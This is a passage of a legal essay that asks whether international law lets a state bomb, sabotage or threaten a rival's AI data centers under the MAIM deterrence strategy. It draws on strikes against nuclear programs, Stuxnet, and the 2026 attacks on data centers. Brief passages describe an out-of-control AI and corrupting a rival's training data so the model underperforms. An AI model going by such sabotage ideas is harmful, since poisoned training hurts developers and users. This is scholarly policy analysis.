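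Loss of control could trigger the right of self-defense only if the AI were already out of control and causing destruction on the scale of a military attack. State B would also have to be unable or unwilling to shut down the data center running the AI. Even then, State A would have to rely on the disputed view that self-defense covers attacks with no state behind them, and extend that view from armed groups to software. But State B's government would also be in danger and might well consent to the strike, in which case State A would not need to claim self-defense.

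## How states responded to earlier preventive strikes and to attacks on data centers

State A's self-defense claim fails under the rules as most governments have understood them. It could still succeed if states have come to accept preventive force, and the main evidence of whether they have is how they reacted to earlier strikes. Supporters of the AI proposals cite some of these strikes, including the 1981 raid on Osirak and the June 2025 attacks on Iran.

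### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nearly finished French-designed research reactor just outside Baghdad. A French engineer was among the dead. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors had accounted for all its declared nuclear material that January.

Israel immediately took responsibility for bombing Iraq's reactor and claimed self-defense under Article 51. Its government wrote to the Security Council that Iraq intended the reactor to produce bombs for use against Israel (Chachko 2018, *The Al-Kibar Strike*). It added that the reactor would soon start operating, and that bombing it after that would have spread radioactive fallout.

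According to the UN Security Council's record of its *2288th Meeting* (1981), Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, wanted to widen the law and called it absurd to apply the strict *Caroline* test to a country facing nuclear destruction. He also quoted the British jurist Humphrey Waldock, who had written that it would be a travesty to make a state wait for a first and perhaps fatal blow. An Iraqi delegate then read out the sentences Blum had skipped, in which Waldock required that UN action had failed and that the attack was "manifestly imminent".

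Other delegates had rejected the claim four days earlier, at the Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981). Uganda's representative pointed out that Israel had planned and rehearsed the raid for months, so it could hardly say it had no time to deliberate. He also denied that a state of war between Israel and Iraq would justify everything. Britain's ambassador said that Iraq had not attacked Israel and that there was no "instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defense".

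On June 19 the Council voted 15 to 0 for *Resolution 487* (1981). It strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter, told Israel to refrain from further attacks or threats of this kind, and considered Iraq entitled to redress. It imposed no sanctions, which Iraq's foreign minister blamed on the American veto.

The United States voted for the resolution, but its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, gave a narrow reason. She said the American judgment that Israel had violated the Charter rested on Israel's failure "to exhaust peaceful means". This objection concerns necessity and leaves room for a lawful strike once diplomacy has failed. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, quotes a much broader American position in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum* (2026). On that view, Israel's attack was unlawful because nothing showed that Iraq had launched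 or was planning an attack, and a state's capacity to destroy its neighbor does not by itself justify force. After four months of failed talks, State A might satisfy Kirkpatrick's objection, but it could not satisfy the broader one.

Osirak is the precedent closest to State A's plan and the clearest evidence that the law forbids such a strike. The Council stressed that Iraq had accepted inspections and complied with them, which helps State A, because a state that had shut inspectors out of its data center would attract less sympathy. But Britain also objected that there had been no armed attack, and that objection would apply equally to a strike on a hidden facility.

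### The silence over Syria, 2007

On September 6, 2007, Israel destroyed a nearly finished reactor at Al-Kibar in eastern Syria. Syria had been building it secretly with North Korean help. Israel did not acknowledge the strike until March 2018, and even then it gave no legal justification. The Security Council held no debate, few governments condemned the attack, and most Arab governments kept quiet.

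Some lawyers read this as a change since Osirak. *Syria Update, and the Evolution of a Right of Counterproliferation-Oriented Preemptive Self-Defense?* (Arms Control Law, 2013) says the facts probably supported "general acquiescence". Chachko warned against treating silence as approval, but suggested that governments might be willing to consider force in a case this extreme, with a secret military reactor close to a hostile neighbor.

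Kevin Jon Heller disagreed in *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (Opinio Juris, 2018). He argued that Israel had not invoked any rule, so other governments had no legal claim to accept or reject. He relied on *Nicaragua*, in which the ICJ refused to attribute to states legal views they had not put forward. The International Law Commission similarly treats silence as possible evidence of acceptance only if a state was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Chachko replied that the bombing itself might have called for a reaction, because the Commission's commentary mentions practices that harm the silent state's interests. That reasoning fits Syria and its neighbors better than distant governments that the raid barely affected.

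Governments may also have stayed silent for non-legal reasons. Israel kept quiet so that President Assad could deny the reactor's existence and avoid retaliating, and a public debate at the UN would have made that harder. Syria had also apparently broken its duty to declare the site to the IAEA, which made defending Syria awkward.

*Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019) found that most conduct and most legal positions on the use of force draw no public response from other governments. Silence is therefore to be expected after many strikes, whether or not anyone thought them lawful. States can also break their silence years later, as the Non-Aligned Movement did in 2012 when it condemned the 2007 raid as "a flagrant violation of the UN Charter".

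### Iran, June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, hitting nuclear sites, missile infrastructure and people working on the nuclear program. On June 22 the United States bombed the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The fighting ended two days later.

Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, set out Israel's case for striking Iran in a letter that its UN ambassador circulated as *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025* (Danon, 2025). Sa'ar wrote that Israel had acted against an "existential and imminent threat", and that this was the "last window of opportunity" to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. He also referred to an "ongoing armed conflict" and to the hundreds of missiles Iran had fired at Israel in 2024. He did not cite Article 51 or specify which of these arguments was the legal basis.

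Sa'ar described a window for stopping Iran from getting a weapon, whereas the last-window test concerns stopping an attack. He tried to connect the two by quoting Iranian leaders' calls for Israel's destruction and alleging that Iran had a concrete plan to achieve it.

The United States cited Article 51 in a letter to the UN Security Council dated 27 June 2025. It said it was acting in collective self-defense of Israel and aimed to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. It described Israel's attack as the latest stage of an existing international armed conflict and did not claim that an Iranian attack was imminent. Collective self-defense depends on the ally's own right to self-defense, so if Israel had no right to attack on 13 June, the United States could not acquire one by helping.

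Most international lawyers reacted very negatively to Israel's operation against Iran, according to Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026). Among the exceptions, Michael Schmitt was open to treating it as lawful anticipatory self-defense. Shany and Cohen thought the nuclear threat was not imminent, but they defended the operation as a response to an armed attack already in progress, arguing that Iran was substantially involved in its allied militias' attacks on Israel. Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie argued that an armed conflict already existed, so only the law on conducting hostilities applied. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law published a reply disputing this.

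*Asian Leaders Condemn Israeli Strikes on Iran* reports that Russia, China, Japan and Saudi Arabia were among the governments that denounced Israel's attack. Iran cited Resolution 487 in its complaint to the UN, according to The New Region's *Iran urges UN to ‘condemn’ Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025). But the United States, which had by then joined the bombing, could veto any similar resolution.

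### Operation Epic Fury, 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The American operation, Epic Fury, had wider aims than the 2025 strikes. The United States wanted to destroy Iran's missiles, missile factories and navy, and to ensure that Iran never obtained nuclear weapons.

The first public explanations for the strikes on Iran conflicted. Israel's defense ministry announced a "preemptive strike", as Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) notes. President Trump said Iran had been about to attack first. Secretary of State Marco Rubio seemed to suggest that the United States had feared Iranian retaliation for an Israeli attack, but later walked this back.

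The United States made its formal legal claim in a letter to the UN Security Council dated 10 March 2026. It invoked its own right of self-defense and the collective self-defense of Israel, and called the campaign against Iran "the latest stage" of the armed conflict it had reported the previous June. Israel sent a letter the same day that invoked Article 51 and a threat to its existence, according to *At the UN the attack on Iran* (Meletis, 2026).

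Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, gave the fullest version of the U.S. argument on April 21 in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". He argued that the conflict with Iran had begun by June 2025 at the latest and that the ceasefire had only paused it. During an ongoing conflict, he reasoned, a state need not show before each operation that another attack is imminent, or assess necessity and proportionality again.

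Finucane replied that Rubinstein had confused an armed conflict with an armed attack. An armed conflict is a factual situation in which the law on conducting hostilities applies, and capturing a single soldier may be enough to create one. The existence of a conflict does not show who attacked first or whether anyone may now use force. Finucane observed that nobody would excuse Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine on the ground that the two countries were already in conflict over Crimea. Rubinstein also identified no Iranian attack on the United States or Israel since the June 2025 war, which Trump had declared over. Omani mediators had expected talks to continue the week after the bombing began, which makes it hard to argue that diplomacy was exhausted.

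This is a convincing reply. But even if Rubinstein were right, his argument would not help State A, which has never fought State B.

Shany and Cohen describe a broad consensus among international lawyers that the strikes were unlawful. In a letter reprinted in CPNN's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026), more than 100 experts said they found no evidence of an imminent Iranian threat. Schmitt and two colleagues had concluded before the strikes that the justification he had considered in 2025 was no longer available. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *Legal Position* (2026), by contrast, defended the strikes as "preemptive self-defense" against an imminent threat, the theory Rubinstein chose not to rely on.

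Governments were more lenient than the lawyers. Canada and Australia supported the operation within hours. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said this was "not the time to lecture our partners and allies". Belgium's foreign minister admitted that the operation did not comply with international norms but called it justified for global security. Spain and Italy denied that it was legal, and France criticized it while blaming Iran for the escalation. Russia and China condemned the attack, and the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response.

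### Is the law loosening?

Every member of the Security Council condemned a strike on one reactor in 1981, but in 2026 several Western democracies backed a far larger campaign and others declined to judge it. That contrast is a reasonable starting point for arguing that the law now tolerates preventive force.

The official American position has also moved a little. In a footnote, Rubinstein wrote that the last effective chance to stop a nuclear attack by a hostile regime would come before the regime had a weapon. Blum made a similar argument in 1981, when the United States voted to condemn Israel. But the footnote is a weak assertion of a new right, because Rubinstein tied the point to openly hostile states with nuclear missiles and his memo's main argument did not need it.

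The way attackers now justify their strikes suggests that the old rule still holds. In 1981 Israel openly argued for a broader right of self-defense and lost 15 to 0. In 2025 it claimed that the threat was imminent, and the United States relied on an existing conflict in which Iran had supposedly attacked first. Both tried to fit their strikes within the accepted rule, which tends to confirm the rule under the ICJ's reasoning in *Nicaragua*. When the United States struck Iran again on June 9, 2026, it cited a specific attack. The president's report to Congress, quoted by the Reiss Center on Law and Security (2026), states that Iran had forced down an American helicopter the day before.

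States can also support a strike politically without accepting that it was lawful. Belgium conceded a violation in its statement. Shany and Cohen compare such reactions to the view of NATO's Kosovo campaign as "illegal but legitimate", which makes sense only if the prohibition still exists. They attribute the leniency partly to Iran's own conduct, including the killing of many thousands of protesters in January 2026. CISAC's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), a reply to Shany and Cohen, calls the attack a war of aggression.

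The second reading describes the law better. State practice is far from uniform, since Russia, China, the African Union and several European governments objected, and few of the others said that preventive force was legal. The first reading better describes the political consequences of a strike, which have clearly become less severe when the target is unpopular. If governments can describe any hostile program as imminent, or any long feud as an armed conflict, the rule may formally remain in force but restrain them very little. The Center for International Policy warns in *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* that China, Russia and others will be able to use each precedent that states accept.

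State A could count on similar leniency only if State B were as isolated as Iran, and the countries with the largest AI projects are not that isolated. The American and Israeli letters also rely heavily on hostile acts such as firing missiles at a state or calling for its destruction, and State B has done neither to State A.

### The Amazon data centers, 2026

None of these strikes was aimed at stopping AI development, but the 2026 war did include attacks on data centers. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that came down nearby damaged a third site, in Bahrain. The strikes started fires and cut the power, and people in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. Just Security reports that the Emirati sites were still not working normally on March 11. American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran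 on March 5, according to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026).

Iran's legal claim covered its whole campaign. On the day the war began, its ambassador told the Security Council that Iran would exercise its right of self-defense and regarded all bases, facilities and assets of hostile forces in the region as "legitimate military objectives", according to the United Nations' *10112th Meeting (PM)*. Iranian state television later said the Revolutionary Guards had struck the data centers "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. That is a poor justification even under the law on conducting hostilities, which requires an attacker to establish a building's military role before bombing it.

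Other governments reacted to Iran's attacks on the Gulf states as a whole. PBS's *World reacts as U.S., Israeli attacks on Iran sprawl into regional war* reports that the Arab League called them "a blatant violation of the sovereignty" of countries that wanted peace, and that Syria condemned only Iran. Völkerrechtsblog's *When Restrain Becomes Complicity* (2026) accepts that Iran could defend itself against the United States and Israel, but finds that its strikes on civilian infrastructure in the Gulf clearly went too far.

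These attacks are weak precedents for State A. Iran said it was concerned about what the data centers might be doing for its enemies in a war that had already started. It did not claim that a model in training there would become dangerous, and no government had to decide whether such a danger could justify starting a war. The legal debate has mostly been about whether the buildings were military objectives. State A would have to address that question only after showing that it could lawfully use force against State B.

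The attacks show why a data center's location matters as much as its owner. Amazon is an American company, but the data centers were in the Emirates and Bahrain, so Iran needed a legal basis for using force against those two countries. AI companies also build data centers abroad, so a government that wanted to cripple an American AI project might find part of it in the Gulf. Proof that the United States was planning an attack would not by itself entitle that government to bomb the host country.

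## Whether covert sabotage and threats need a different justification

Iran attacked the Amazon data centers with drones, and nobody doubted that this was force. Most of the attacks that MAIM contemplates are quieter. State A might corrupt the training data of State B's company, so that the finished model performs poorly and the engineers blame their own mistakes. If that is not a use of force, State A does not need B's consent, Security Council authorization or a claim of self-defense against an armed attack. State A would still have to comply with other rules of international law, or have a legal excuse for breaking them.

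### When a cyber operation counts as force

Lawyers usually compare a cyber operation's "scale and effects" with those of ordinary armed force. The phrase comes from the ICJ's test for an armed attack in *Nicaragua*, but many governments, including Australia in its 2020 position, now also apply it to the lower threshold for a use of force. States insist on judging each case separately, according to *Scenario 17* in an online legal guide from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center in Estonia.

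Whether a cyber operation counts as a use of force depends mainly on the physical harm it causes. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2023) lists causing a nuclear meltdown, opening a dam and crashing aircraft by interfering with air traffic control as examples. It also summarizes criteria proposed by Michael Schmitt, who defended the last-window test. Under that summary, physical harm to people or property is enough by itself, and minor inconvenience is never enough. States disagree about operations that cause large financial losses without physical damage. The Netherlands has said that very serious economic damage might qualify, but few governments have gone that far.

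The example ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* has separate thresholds for covert sabotage, overt sabotage and physical attack. The legal threshold does not match any of them exactly:

- **Espionage**, such as reading developers' messages through a flaw in their phones, is not force. The ladder classes the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as covert sabotage, but legally it is closer to spying, because the company still has its own copy.
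- **Degrading a training run** is probably not force either. The company may lose months of work, but its chips and buildings are intact.
- **Physical damage to equipment** may be force. Shutting down the cooling until thousands of chips burn out has much the same result as a small bomb. Making a few extra chips fail each week would probably fall short.
- **A missile strike** is force, and one that destroyed a large data center would almost certainly be an armed attack.

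A higher rung on the ladder can therefore be legally milder than a lower one. Deleting a company's code breaks no hardware, but the ladder counts it as overt sabotage and ranks it above secretly wearing out the company's chips, which does break hardware.

The ladder also includes cyberattacks on the power plants that supply data centers. CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, about an attack on a power grid, treats the absence of destructive effects as a strong reason not to call an operation an armed attack. That assessment would change if the operation caused a blackout that spread to hospitals and patients died.

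State B's right to hit back depends on the same distinctions. CCDCOE's *Self defence* notes that the United States interprets that right unusually broadly. If a government burned out chips in an American data center, intending a moderate step, the United States might therefore consider itself legally entitled to respond militarily.

### What Stuxnet shows

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the best test of the threshold. The program entered the control systems of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz and changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. By common estimates, it wrecked about a thousand of them. Agents with explosives could have done similar damage, so Stuxnet looks like a use of force under the scale-and-effects test. It is more doubtful whether it was also an armed attack, and the Tallinn Manual, the leading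 study of international law in cyberspace, records disagreement among its experts on that question.

Governments have said much less. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, note in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* that no state has called Stuxnet a use of force. Iran played down the damage. The United States and Israel never officially acknowledged the operation, so they offered no legal justification and sent no report to the Security Council. Self-defense is therefore a poor fit for covert operations, because Article 51 requires states to report its use to the Council.

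The silence over Stuxnet is poor evidence that it was lawful, for the same reasons as the silence over Israel's 2007 raid on Syria. Iran did not want to draw attention to its weakness, and other governments may have wanted to keep the option of using such sabotage themselves. But the silence suggests that a state that sabotaged chips in this way might face few formal accusations.

The comparison with Stuxnet also applies to only part of what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose. Tampering that makes chips fail closely resembles Stuxnet, but corrupting training data breaks no machines, so it is easier to justify.

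### Sabotage that falls short of force

Corn and Jensen analyze an operation very similar to State A's, in which the United States corrupts the data that China uses to develop AI. They think data poisoning is unlikely to be a use of force, and turn to the rule of non-intervention, which forbids one state to coerce another on matters the other is free to decide.

Corn and Jensen argue that whether the operation is coercive depends on the result the saboteur intends. The United States might break the rule if it meant to dictate China's conduct or take away one of its protected prerogatives, but a carefully designed operation that only slowed China down might break no rule. Corn and Jensen do not advocate such operations, and they acknowledge that there is little state practice to rely on.

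MAIM is harder to defend than Corn and Jensen's example because its purpose is to change a rival's policy. MIRI's essay on MAIM describes it as using the threat of sabotage "to coerce rivals" into limiting their AI development. Governments are normally free to decide how far to develop a technology. A secret operation that only delayed State B would be closer to the example they consider lawful, but it would deter nobody until B found out about it. If B had accepted a training limit by treaty, the decision would no longer be B's alone, and State A would have a better answer to the charge of intervention.

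Corn and Jensen also point to a long history of peacetime sabotage, including the German agents who blew up munitions at Black Tom in New York harbor in 1916. This history shows that states commit sabotage, but not that they accept it as lawful. The United States pursued a claim over Black Tom, and an international commission held Germany liable in 1939.

Many governments also recognize a rule that states must respect one another's sovereignty. France and Germany, among others, think a cyber operation can violate this rule without coercing anyone, for instance by damaging equipment on another state's territory. Britain denies that such a rule, separate from non-intervention, exists for cyber operations, and the United States has avoided taking a position. Corn and Jensen do not discuss sovereignty as a separate rule in their post, so their conclusion that some sabotage is lawful is fairly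 safe on the British view but much less so on the German one.

Using human agents would be legally riskier. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mention insiders whom a government has planted or extorted. In 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbor to prevent a protest against French nuclear tests, and a photographer died. New Zealand did not respond with force, but the UN Secretary-General called the attack contrary to international law and ruled that France had to apologize and pay $7 million. Like State B's data center, the ship was a private target that a foreign government considered a threat to its security.

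### Countermeasures need a prior wrong

If State A's sabotage violates sovereignty or the rule of non-intervention, State A might defend it as a countermeasure. Under Articles 49 and 50 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, that defense works only if State B has broken international law and the sabotage does not amount to force. Corrupting a training run might therefore be allowed, but burning out thousands of chips would probably count as force, which a countermeasure cannot justify whatever State B has done.

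State A must then identify the legal duty that State B has broken. This is easy if B has joined a treaty and exceeded its training limit. Without a treaty, building advanced AI is not in itself unlawful. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI research does not usually amount to a prohibited intervention, so it would not normally justify countermeasures.

The best candidate is the duty to regulate that Druzin and colleagues derive from the precautionary principle and the human right to life. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the principle requires. Existing laws such as the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention do not address the risk of extinction.

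Even if the duty exists, State B could perhaps satisfy it with licensing and safety tests while the training run went ahead, and State A would then have to stop its sabotage. It is also unclear whether State A could act at all, because a duty to protect humanity is owed to every state and State A has not yet suffered an injury of its own. The Commission left open whether a state in that position may take countermeasures.

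State A might instead point to some other wrong, such as a destructive hack by State B's intelligence service. It could respond to that, but only to make B stop hacking and repair the damage. It could not use the hack as a pretext for ending B's AI program.

Countermeasures must also be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. Locking the company out of its computers until B complied might qualify, but wiping the only copy of a model would not. A state normally has to demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, although Britain says it does not always have to give notice before a cyber countermeasure.

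More basically, sabotage that works only while nobody notices it is hard to describe as an attempt to induce compliance. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which helps an attacker hide sabotage. But if State B's engineers think they have a bug, B's government has no reason to change its conduct.

### Whether necessity fits AI better than self-defense

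Under Article 25, a state may plead necessity to excuse a breach of international law if the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. The plea does not depend on any wrongdoing by State B, and it is separate from the necessity that a state must show in self-defense.

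The plea fits the danger from AI quite well, especially if State A fears that the company will lose control of its model. State A would not have to find an attacker, prove hostile intent or attribute a company's conduct to a government. The survival of its population is clearly an essential interest.

The nearest precedent is Britain's response to the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967, outside British territorial waters. Its oil threatened the English coast. After other measures had failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. It gave no legal justification but stressed the extreme danger, and no government protested. Like State A, Britain was destroying foreign private property to prevent a disaster. But the ship was a wreck outside any other state's territory, and the oil was already in the water.

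Necessity has a somewhat more flexible imminence requirement than self-defense. The ICJ considered a plea of necessity in 1997, after Hungary abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube for fear of environmental damage. The Court accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is already certain to happen, so State A's four months would not defeat its plea. But the Court rejected Hungary's plea, partly because the dangers were uncertain and Hungary had other ways of dealing with them. State A would have the same two problems. Some scientific uncertainty is acceptable if the evidence clearly establishes the peril, but experts disagree about whether the peril from ASI exists at all.

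Governments racing to build ASI may also have trouble pleading necessity, because a state cannot do so if it contributed substantially to the situation. If State A's AI program had pushed State B to speed up, B could argue that A had helped create the danger. This objection would apply to the United States and China, the two countries MAIM is mainly about, but much less to a country with no frontier AI project.

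Under Article 26, necessity also cannot excuse breaching a peremptory norm. Aggression violates such a norm, so the plea would almost certainly fail for a missile strike. Some lawyers think it might excuse minor uses of force outside the norm's core, which could include damaging some chips. The usual reply is that the Charter lists all the exceptions to its ban on force, and a government cannot add to them by pleading necessity. In 1914 Germany's chancellor defended the invasion of Belgium by saying that necessity knows no law, and lawyers still cite this as the classic abuse of the plea.

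Necessity fits the AI danger better than self-defense does, but it excuses much less. It might cover an operation that corrupted a training run if the run was days from finishing and most experts considered the model uncontrollable. State A would have to admit responsibility to plead necessity, and it might still have to compensate the company for its losses.

### Announcing an attack in advance

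A state that deters others has to tell them what it will do, and Article 2(4) forbids threats of force as well as force itself. The International Court of Justice (1996) said in its nuclear weapons opinion that a state may sometimes signal that it will use force if certain events occur, but that declaring a readiness to use unlawful force is itself unlawful. The Court's examples included threatening a state to make it "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". No government had told the Court that threatening unlawful force was lawful, not even those that defended nuclear deterrence.

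*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that each side's readiness to maim be "common knowledge". On the Court's reasoning, each warning in a published escalation ladder has to be assessed separately. A warning that State A will spy is not a threat of force, but a warning that it will bomb any data center that fully automates AI research is, and that threat is unlawful unless State A would have a legal basis for the bombing. A warning of sabotage short of force does not violate Article 2(4), but it may well be unlawful intervention because it is openly meant to change State B's policy.

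A government could reduce the problem by being vague. The Court said that whether a signal is a threat depends on various factors, and it did not accept that merely possessing nuclear weapons is always a threat. Building cyberweapons and saying little about them would probably be lawful too. But an escalation ladder that names its triggers and targets deters better and is easier to classify as a threat.

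In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky advises being "very clear about all of this in advance". His sample message to North Korea is plainly a threat of force. Such a warning gives the government a chance to comply and the staff a chance to leave. But if the strike would be unlawful, the warning is itself a violation, even if North Korea complies and no strike takes place.

With the Security Council's authorization the same message would be lawful, as the ultimatum to Iraq in Resolution 678 was.

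*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, raises a version of this problem. A government that ratified Article XII would be declaring that it is ready to attack even countries that never joined. A general treaty clause may be too indefinite to count as a threat against any particular country, but a letter that cited the clause and named a data center would be specific enough.

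### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

A defender of these warnings could reply that states have for decades threatened to destroy cities with nuclear weapons, which is far worse than threatening to disable one building. All five permanent members of the Security Council keep nuclear weapons and let others know that they might use them. The International Court of Justice declined to rule on the "policy of deterrence", and noted that a number of states had followed it for most of the Cold War and still did. It also found that strong support for deterrence helped prevent a customary ban on nuclear weapons from forming.

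This toleration has limits. In 2022 the leaders of the G20, whose members include Russia, China and the United States, declared it inadmissible to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network's *Thirty years later, the ICJ’s advisory opinion on nuclear weapons still matters* (2026) argues that deterrence creates no legal exception, and urges governments to object to nuclear threats even when allies make them. It cites President Putin's threats over Ukraine and President Trump's remarks during the war with Iran.

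The more important difference is what would trigger the threatened force. The Court described nuclear deterrence as a way to discourage military aggression, so a nuclear state can at least claim self-defense. Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack because a rival is doing research. A closer nuclear comparison would be a threat to bomb a country for building a reactor. The Security Council, in its resolution on Osirak, called on Israel to refrain from such threats as well as from attacks.
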